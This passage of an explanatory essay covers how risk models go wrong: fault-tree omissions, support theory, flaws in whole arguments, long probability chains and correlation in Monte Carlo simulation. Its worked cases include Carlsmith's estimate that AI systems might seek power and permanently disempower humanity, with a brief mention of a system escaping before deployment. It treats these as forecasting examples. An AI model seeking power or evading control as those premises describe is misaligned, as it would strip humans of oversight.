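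A formula with the wrong shape can cause far larger errors, especially outside the range of the data. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses data from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack followed a power law: on a graph with two logarithmic axes, the probability of at least x deaths falls in a straight line as x increases. Extending that line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously.

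The data covered about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation added seven more. If the line curved down very slightly, the result could be 1,000 times lower. The slope had also varied over the 50 years, from 1.5 to 3. If two lines with those slopes met where the data end, they would differ by a factor of about 30 billion at the end of the extrapolation. An analyst can treat the slope as an uncertain parameter, but a model that contains only straight lines can't represent the possibility that the line curves.

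Another common mistake is to hold something fixed that will change. A flood model might multiply the yearly chance of a flood by a fixed amount of damage per flood, so a new levee that reduces the chance appears to reduce the expected loss. But people build more on land that seems protected. According to Slovic and colleagues, damage per flood grew so much behind dams and levees that the average yearly loss became larger than before.

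An estimator can also picture different scenarios for different components. The museum's 20% chance of an attempt may mostly reflect attempts by amateurs, while the chief pictured skilled professionals when estimating the other two steps. If professionals try to rob the museum in only 2% of years, and amateurs never get past the alarm, the chance of a theft is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.06%, a tenth of the chief's answer. The remedy is to estimate every component within one scenario at a time and then average over the scenarios, as in the flood example.

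### What a direct judgement includes

A direct estimate can include the risk from dishonest employees even if the chief has never thought about them. If the chief knows of 50 similar museums, and about one of them has a painting stolen each year, the estimate would be around 2% a year. That frequency includes thefts by every route.

The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain that they had solved the many problems that arose during construction. Slovic and colleagues report that engineers typically did not calculate a dam's probability of failure, although about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. That frequency is a direct estimate of the risk, and it includes failures caused by mistakes the engineers had not imagined.

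The advantage disappears when a person has no past cases to draw on and judges a risk by imagining how it might happen. Such an estimate is a decomposed model with one route and no arithmetic. Experience can also mislead. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people who managed land on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as a limit on what they could lose. A direct estimate also does not protect against a cause that nobody knows about. When Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, nobody could have allowed for heat from radioactivity, because physicists had not yet discovered it.

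### The fault-tree experiments

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a model leaves out. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by this problem and estimated how many delays came from each branch. One group saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed.

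If people had noticed the omissions, the share for "all other problems" would have grown by the whole share of the missing branches, but it grew by much less. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
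| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved 16% of the missing share into "other" in one case and 28% in the second. The mechanics moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh, but even the mechanics left more than half of the missing share out of "other". The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. The "consistent answer" is based on what other people said when they saw the full tree, not on records of why cars fail to start. The experiment therefore shows that the omission changed people's answers, but not which answers were closest to the truth.

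In a follow-up study, people who had seen a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason than people who had seen the full tree. An incomplete model can therefore bias a direct estimate if the estimator sees the model first.

The reason people behave like this is less clear. They may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate these explanations by changing how credible the tree's source seemed and, separately, by asking people to think of causes. The distinction matters in practice because remembering causes better will not help someone who assumes that the model's author has already checked.

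### Support theory

The way a model divides its categories can change the answer even when nothing is missing. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains such results by treating probability judgements as judgements about descriptions. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, s. When people judge whether A or B is true, the probability they give to A is:

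P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. According to the theory, "unpacking" a category into named parts tends to increase its support, either by reminding people of possibilities or by making them more vivid. If people judge each part separately, the total tends to be higher still:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A catch-all such as "any other cause" therefore gets too little weight. In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, Brenner and Koehler (1999) model this by multiplying the support of everything inside the catch-all by a weight w, which is below 1. Suppose five routes each have a support of 1, exactly one of them occurred, and w is 0.6. Someone who judges one route against all the others will give it 1 / (1 + 0.6 × 4), or 29%, when the consistent answer is 20%. Five such judgements add up to 147%. Earlier work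 by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky suggested that w is smaller when the route being judged has stronger support. If so, people neglect the alternatives most when one way for things to go wrong is obvious.

Doctors made both kinds of error in experiments by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), reported in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. The researchers described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses to consider, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

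In another test, 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability that a heart attack patient's survival time would fall in one of four periods. The periods covered every possibility, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. The excess seems to arise because each physician lumped the other three periods together. With only two outcomes, the excess disappeared. Some medical students estimated the probability that the same patient would survive the hospital stay, and others estimated the probability that the patient would die during it. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

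These findings suggest that a risk model can err in either direction. A route that the modeller leaves in the "other" category will probably get too little weight. But if the modeller asks experts for separate probabilities of ten routes and combines them with an OR rule, the total may be too high even though every route is real.

Later research supports some parts of this account better than others. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 participants to repeat earlier experiments on how the way possibilities are divided affects judgement. They mostly confirmed the effect but found it weaker than originally reported. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking also raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel.

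However, naming examples can also lower a judgement of probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful girl who loved her stuffed animals hated some types of pets. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56.2% when no example was named, 57.3% when the question named a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 44.6% when it named an untypical one, such as horses. Similarly, a modeller who illustrates "other causes" with something far-fetched could make the category seem less likely.

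Showing people probabilities can also backfire. In research on the "unlikelihood effect", people judged an outcome less likely after they learned the probability of every route to it, perhaps because each probability was small. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves reanalysed the original data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers produced much of the effect.

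### Flaws in the whole argument

Ord and colleagues extend the idea of a missing route to an entire risk assessment. Let X mean that a catastrophe happens, and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report that concludes that the risk is one in a billion has estimated P(X|A), because its authors cannot allow for every mistake that they might have made. The reader needs P(X):

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

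Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same correction would have made almost no difference.

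A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need a retraction. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which put the chance of producing a hypothetical particle that could destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk.

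After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but people could only make that argument on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not by itself mean that the danger is real.

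When a model reports a risk of one in a billion, an unknown flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion. With a reported risk of 50%, the flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

P(X|not A) is harder to defend, because it is guesswork. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it for a particle collider, but they argue that crude values are enough to show a problem, since P(X) can't be lower than the second term. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that term stays below one in a billion only if P(X|not A) is below one in a million. Anyone who accepts the report's figure is therefore also making a very confident guess about P(X|not A). *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that decision-makers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also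 a choice.

These replies are reasons to distrust the reported figure, but they don't establish a replacement. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000 if P(X|not A) is 1 in 10, but 2 in a billion if it is one in a million. A reasonable starting point is the direct estimate the reader would have made without the report, because that estimate remains if the report's argument fails. This also explains why the formula doesn't make every action look dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems equally likely to do so.

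The formula matters most when the estimated probability is very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Even a one in a billion chance of a flaw, combined with a one in a billion risk if the flaw exists, would make the total probability at least 10²² times higher.

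Separate arguments for the same conclusion can reduce P(not A). Mangano and Steven Giddings used three to show that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would be harmless. Such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and if they could lose it, black holes of this kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. However, the arguments share some physics, so their failures are probably not independent.

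### Why sensitivity analysis misses these errors

Analysts often check a model by changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If the museum's chief halves and doubles each of the three probabilities in turn, the answer stays between 0.3% and 1.2%. Every answer in that range comes from the same formula, which leaves out employees, so the range can look reassuring even if the formula is wrong. In the equation Z = f(X) + δ from the first section, the chief has varied f(X) but learned nothing about δ.

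Doubling all three inputs together gives 4.8%, so a wide enough range may contain the true 2.6% by luck. The chief would still wrongly conclude from the model that a perfect alarm would reduce the risk to zero, when it would leave the 2% risk from employees.

Plenty of good data can hide an error in a model's structure. Vose Software's *The quality of a risk analysis* gives the example of a new bacterium for which nobody has measured how the dose affects the chance of illness, so the analyst borrows data on a similar bacterium. If those data are excellent, varying them from the low to the high end of their uncertainty hardly changes the result. The analyst should be much less sure that the two bacteria are alike, but the model has no input for that uncertainty.

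A modeler can turn some doubts about structure into inputs, as with the refund rate in the invoice example. Vose Software also suggests building two or three crude models on different assumptions to see whether they lead to the same conclusion. Both methods can test only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

### Leak terms

A leak term is a partial repair for missing routes. It is a probability, λ, that stands for every route the model does not list:

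P = 1 − (1 − P_listed)(1 − λ)

With λ at 2%, the museum's model gives the correct 2.6%, even if the chief does not know that the thieves missing from the list are employees. The best source for λ is a record of past cases. If three-quarters of thefts from similar museums happened in ways not on the chief's list, the listed routes make up a quarter of the risk, so the total is about 2.4% and λ is about 1.8%.

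Without such records, the modeller has to estimate λ, which covers everything the modeller has failed to think of, directly. The fault-tree experiments suggest this estimate will be too low. If the chief assigned 14% of the total to unlisted routes, as one group of students did, λ would be only 0.1% and the model's answer would rise from 0.6% to 0.7%.

A leak term can only raise the result, so it cannot correct a model that is too high because it counts one crime under two headings or combines the number of amateur thieves with the skill of professionals. It also does not show the museum what to guard against. When the listed risk is very small, λ determines almost the whole result. The second term in Ord and colleagues' formula is in effect a leak term for a whole argument, and in their example it accounts for 99.9% of the risk.

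## Do long chains of probabilities give answers that are too low?

The museum's security chief multiplied three probabilities, but forecasts of political upsets and new technologies often multiply six or ten. The product can be tiny even when every step looks fairly likely. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, named this way of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy" and advised people not to use it at all.

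Yudkowsky mainly objects that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The chain rule requires the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, but people tend to estimate it from the world as they now see it. Even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the outcome, the error behind the museum's missing employees. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can push the answer towards zero by adding steps.

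### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put Trump's chances at 2%. An extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) gives the calculation, which assumes a 50% chance of surviving each stage and so a 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, chance of surviving all six.

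By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages and still had to collect enough delegates and win the convention. Silver's assumption implied a 25% chance of passing both remaining stages, while prices on betting markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky split the market's figure into roughly 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, and noted that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without market prices to support them.

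Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports. The result alone is weak evidence against the forecast, since events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 74% for the last two stages is more informative, but it doesn't show that 2% was wildly wrong. If 50% was right for each of the first four stages and the markets were right about the last two, Trump's initial chance was 0.5⁴ × 0.74, or about 5%. The markets could also use months of news that nobody had in August. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting figure might have been reasonable but objects to the logic behind it. Someone who keeps the odds at 50% for every stage learns nothing about a candidate from four successes in a row.

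Early success can also change the later odds directly. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him. A forecaster therefore had two reasons to raise the later probabilities. Trump was a stronger candidate than expected, and the rules helped whoever was still ahead.

### Hidden factors

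The size of the product's error depends on how much the steps have in common. Suppose an attacker must get past five defences to reach a company's payment system. The company thinks the attacker is equally likely to be an expert, who gets past each defence 90% of the time, or an amateur, who does so 10% of the time. Once the attacker's type is known, the five attempts are independent.

Suppose an attacker must get past five defences and is equally likely to be an expert, who gets past each one 90% of the time, or an amateur, who gets past each one 10% of the time. On average, each defence has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the five chances as if they were independent gives about 3%. But an expert gets past all five 59% of the time and an amateur almost never does, so the true chance is about 30%, nearly ten times as high.

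The chain rule gives the right answer if the company updates its opinion of the attacker after each success:

| Defence | Chance that the attacker is an expert, given success so far | Chance of getting past this defence | Chance of getting past every defence up to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| Third | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 89.9% | 32.8% |
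| Fifth | Over 99.9% | 90% | 29.5% |

Most of the change comes after the first success. A company that keeps using 50% is wrong by 32 percentage points on the second probability and by about 40 on each of the other three, and these errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

With an OR rule, the same mistake makes the answer too high. Suppose the five defences protect five separate databases, the attacker tries all of them, and any breach would be a disaster. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 97% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.5⁵). But an amateur fails at all five 59% of the time, so the true chance is about 70%. Someone who argues that a disaster is nearly certain because it could happen in many ways may be making the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

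A modeller can add the hidden factor to the model, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends in replies published within Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith suggests that if Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should separately estimate the probability that he is one, and also allow for the possibility that he wins even if he isn't.

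In an invented example, Trump has a 10% chance of being an exceptional campaigner, who survives each stage with a probability of 90%. Otherwise, he survives each stage with a probability of 30%. His chance of surviving the first stage is 36%, and multiplying that figure across six stages gives only 0.2%. The correct chance of surviving all six is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.3⁶, or 5.4%. After four successes, the probability that he is an exceptional campaigner has risen from 10% to 90%, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 74%, the same as the market's figure. A forecaster could therefore have been right to call Trump a long shot in August and the favourite after four stages, but only with a model in which each success was evidence that he was an exceptional campaigner.

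### The pull towards the middle

Even without a hidden factor, a chain can give too low an answer if the forecaster avoids probabilities close to 100%. If an outcome has a 90% chance of happening and a forecaster splits it into ten equally likely steps, each step must have a conditional probability of about 99%. A forecaster who thinks it reckless to go above 95% will get 60% for the whole chain, and one who stops at 90% will get 35%. Yudkowsky thinks this is a particular danger for people who have read a lot about overconfidence. A sceptic also has an incentive to list more steps, because each extra step lowers the answer further.

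Pulling probability estimates towards the middle lowers a chain's answer if most steps are nearly certain and raises it if most are very unlikely, as probably happened with the Argentine immigration question. Chains about social or technological change usually contain some steps of each kind, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

The choice of which outcome to split also matters, because splitting either disaster or survival into many steps can make that outcome look unlikely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines someone estimating whether humanity will survive 100 years of superintelligent AI by giving each year a 99% chance of survival. The product is 37%, which implies a 63% chance of catastrophe. But the person may have chosen 99% only because it seemed reasonable for a year they knew nothing about.

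### Replies to the charge

The chain rule is a theorem, so a chain with the right conditional probabilities and no missing routes gives the right answer however long it is. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post therefore dislike the word "fallacy". It blurs the difference between splitting an outcome into stages and splitting it badly, and lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

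Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether people frozen after death could later be revived, an egregious example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was already conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and that he had left out other routes to success because they seemed much less likely. He also said that two friends had mostly convinced him cryonics would work and that he became sceptical when he did the calculation, so he had not set out to get a low answer. He wanted to see more examples of how multiplying probabilities in this way performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

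Kaufman's request was fair, because Yudkowsky's post describes only one forecast that events had tested. But labelling a probability "conditional" doesn't guarantee that the estimator has revised it enough. One commenter calculated that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also make most of the later failures less likely, including a failure to develop revival technology. Few people could revise each of Kaufman's roughly 30 probabilities for every such explanation.

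Another comment quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used chains of probabilities "all the time" and did not consider them inaccurate. This counts against Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the method altogether, but it is one person's recollection, and tournament questions mostly concern the near future, where chains can be short and forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

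Direct estimates can also be biased, because people sometimes judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts (the conjunction fallacy). Carlsmith gives an extreme example of an outcome that requires several unlikely events: a person wins the lottery and, shortly afterwards, is struck by lightning on New Year's Day while being eaten by a shark. Multiplying the probabilities is clearly appropriate in that case. The success of someone's detailed plan for a technology can also require several unlikely events, though less obviously, and a single judgement of the whole may hide how much has to go right.

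### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

Carlsmith (2022) faced these problems in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity and destroy most of the value of its future. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. Carlsmith gave each premise in the chain a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

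| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
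| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises is about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which some premise is false, such as one that begins when a system escapes before anyone decides to use it. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warns that people may not revise the probabilities of later premises enough when they imagine earlier ones coming true, and that reluctance to give high probabilities makes the answer depend on the number of premises. But he adds that a shorter argument can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he reduced the chain to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is a weak test, because he had already settled on the longer version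 and tried to make the two consistent. He acknowledges that the exercise does little to remove any bias.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report and argued that it committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps at 50% each give about 1.6%, whereas three give 12.5%, so Soares thought the shorter version was better but didn't fully solve the problem. He recommended also listing everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and then reconciling the two chains. Carlsmith objected that such a list can also include steps that aren't necessary. For example, humanity might survive even if advanced AI arrives soon, or if the research community is mediocre but controlling AI turns out to be easy.

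For the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was probably too low. Since both men used the same three steps, the number of steps cannot explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about AI, as Soares said.

The two agreed that if the first few stages unfold as someone predicted, that person's whole picture gains credibility and the remaining stages become more likely. Carlsmith suggested some factors that might link his premises, including very rapid AI progress, a generally incompetent response from society, or Yudkowsky being right about the subject as a whole. But he saw no reason why the difficulty of controlling AI should depend on when it arrives or how well society responds. He thought the main link between those premises was correlated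 uncertainty.

The other published reviews, whose overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to 65%, suggest how much this could matter. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise often gave high probabilities to others. A later forum post found that most of the correlations between the reviewers' answers to different premises were positive. Its author warned readers to put almost no trust in the post's significance test, partly because the correlations were not independent of each other. A few general attitudes, such as pessimism about how society handles powerful incentives, could explain the pattern.

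Nine reviewers gave a probability for every premise. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. The second method is correct for someone who thinks that one of the nine is right but has no idea which, because it keeps each reviewer's high or low answers together. The reviewers correspond to the expert and the amateur in the attacker example. The exact figures mean little because there are so few reviewers, and two of them account for nearly three-quarters of the 11%. One of those two, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six answers that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%, and mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy among his concerns.

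A separate exercise in 2023 used superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Their median overall estimate was 1%, but their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. This gap could arise even if each person's numbers were consistent, because the median for each premise may come from a different person. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. For the last three, their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their lower result came entirely from these later premises, because they thought it much less likely that AI systems would cause huge damage or take power.

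### A newer version of the dispute

In a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk from superintelligent AI in five stages. Restated as steps towards catastrophe, the stages were a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that people don't shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can overpower humanity. Multiplying these gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe.

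Bentham's Bulldog replied to the fallacy in advance, arguing that each probability was conditional and that the case was unlike Trump's, in which passing the first few stages made passing the rest very likely. Harms answered that it isn't enough for people to tell themselves that they are conditioning on the earlier stages. He also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, which Bentham's Bulldog estimated separately at 8%.

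If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which should also reduce confidence in better methods. Raising those methods' chance of failure from 30% to 60% would double the final probability to 5.2%. But 30% could be about right if researchers respond to the first failure by working much harder on the problem. Pointing out a possible fallacy gives a reason to examine the 30% figure, but choosing the right figure requires an argument about AI research.

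### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) built an even longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an essay contest. They counted artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "transformative" only if it could do nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of human labor and companies were using it on a large scale.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
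|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
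| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying so many is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny having ignored other routes or used unconditional probabilities. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world. They also thought that war and strict regulation would become more likely as AI advanced, so the steps don't all share a factor that makes success at one raise the chances of the next.

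They also argue that reaching more than 10% would take probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". Ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of 79% to give 10%, and 93% to give 50%. It is better to judge each number by the evidence for it than by how it feels, because the market's implied figures for Trump's last two stages would also have felt too high.

The cost step has by far the lowest probability, for reasons unrelated to the length of the chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and they think AGI could need up to 10,000 times more or fewer. They judged hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. The amount of computation AGI needs also affects the step about chips and electricity. If AGI is cheap to run, it probably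 needs fewer chips, so the factories will be easier to build. The 46% estimate for that step may be too low for this reason, but raising it to 80% would lift the final answer only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

The progress of AI in programming and mathematics since 2023 is most relevant to the first two steps. If both were certain, the chain would give 1.7%. The surge in spending on data centres is relevant to the step about chips and electricity, and if that step were also certain, the result would be 3.6%. To pass 10%, the cost step would also have to rise from 16% to about 44%. The most useful evidence about that step is what AI systems cost to run when they do work for which a person would charge $25 an hour. Skill at software and mathematics is much weaker evidence about cheap robots, and each year without a major war or pandemic removes only a little of the risk of derailment.

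Setting a completed step to 100% and leaving the other probabilities unchanged would repeat the mistake in the Trump forecast. All ten steps share a deadline, so if the algorithms arrive in 2028 instead of 2042, engineers have 14 more years to reduce costs and build robots and factories. Suppose the first two steps succeed early, and this raises the probabilities for cost, robots and chip production to 30%, 80% and 70%. The product of all ten is then 6.3%. But if early success also alarms governments, and the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation and by war each fall from 70% to 50%, the product drops to 3.2%.

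## Why does assuming independence make the range of results too narrow?

Many risk models built from parts use Monte Carlo simulation to give a range as well as a single figure. If the computer draws a value for each component independently, a high value of one will often coincide with a low value of another, and the two partly cancel. Positive correlation makes this rarer, so extreme results become more common.

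Suppose a risk is the product of three factors, each equally likely to be five times its central estimate or a fifth of it. If the factors are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations. In six of them, one factor is wrong in the opposite direction from the other two, so the product is wrong by a factor of 5. In the other two, all three are wrong in the same direction, so the product is wrong by a factor of 125. But if a hidden cause moves all three factors together, the product is always wrong by a factor of 125, even though each factor is no more uncertain than before.

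### Sums and products

The variance formula from the first section shows how much the range widens when errors in the parts cancel less. Suppose a city expects floods to cost each of its three districts $10 million over the next decade, with a standard deviation of $4 million per district. The expected total is $30 million whatever the correlation between districts. If the three uncertainties are independent, the total has a variance of 3 × 4² = 48 and a standard deviation of $6.9 million. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the covariance terms add another 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 4² = 48, and the standard deviation rises to $9.8 million. With full correlation, it is $12 million.

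For a product, the same formula applies to the logarithms. Suppose the finance director of the firm that receives forged invoices is now unsure about all three components. The median estimates are 200 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $50,000 of damage per success. Each 90% range runs from a fifth of the median to five times it, so the range for attempts is 40 to 1,000 a year.

Assume that each component has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A bell curve's 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so each logarithm has a standard deviation σ of ln 5 / 1.645, or 0.978. If every pair of logarithms has correlation ρ, and the three jointly follow a normal distribution, then:

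variance of the product's logarithm = 3σ² + 2 × 3ρσ² = 3σ²(1 + 2ρ)

The median of the product is $100,000 whatever the correlation, but nearly everything else changes:

| Expected annual loss | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Full correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the logarithm | 2.87 | 5.74 | 8.62 |
| Reach of the 90% range either side of the median | Factor of 16 | Factor of 52 | Factor of 125 |
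| 90% range | $6,200 to $1.6 million | $1,900 to $5.2 million | $800 to $12.5 million |
| Mean divided by median | 4.2 | 18 | 74 |
| Mean | $420,000 | $1.8 million | $7.4 million |
| Chance of exceeding 50 times the median ($5 million) | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Multiplying the three upper limits together gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times the median, which is the right upper limit only if the components are fully correlated. For most real models, the components are neither fully correlated nor unrelated, so the right limit is somewhere between this one and the one calculated by assuming independence. The table shows how far apart the two are.

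### Why correlation changes the mean of a product

Correlation did not affect the city's expected total, but it multiplied the firm's mean loss. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. The mean of a product has an extra term:

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

Suppose the firm will receive either 100 or 300 forged invoices, at an average cost of either $1,000 or $3,000 each. The product of the two means, 200 and $2,000, is $400,000. If the higher number always comes with the higher cost, the loss is either $100,000 or $900,000, with a mean of $500,000. If the higher number always comes with the lower cost, the loss is always $300,000. Each extra invoice adds more to the loss when the average cost is high, so the mean loss depends on whether the two high values occur together. In a sum, a high value adds the same amount whatever the other value is.

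In the lognormal example, the mean of each component is 1.61 times its median, because a few very high values pull it up. Multiplying the three means gives 1.61³, or 4.2 times the product's median, but this equals the product's mean only if the components are independent. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(variance of the logarithm / 2), so a correlation that widens the range also raises the mean.

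This can change a decision even if the decision-maker looks only at the mean. A system that would stop all the forgeries for $1 million a year is a bad purchase if the mean loss is $420,000, but a good one if it is $1.8 million.

With an OR rule, positive correlation lowers the mean, as it did for the attacker and the five databases in the previous section. The probability that at least one of two independent events happens is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, and positive correlation between the uncertain estimates of p₁ and p₂ raises the average of p₁p₂, which is subtracted. When both probabilities are small, p₁p₂ is tiny and the OR rule is almost a sum, so correlation barely changes the mean but still widens the range.

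### Why the error grows with the number of components

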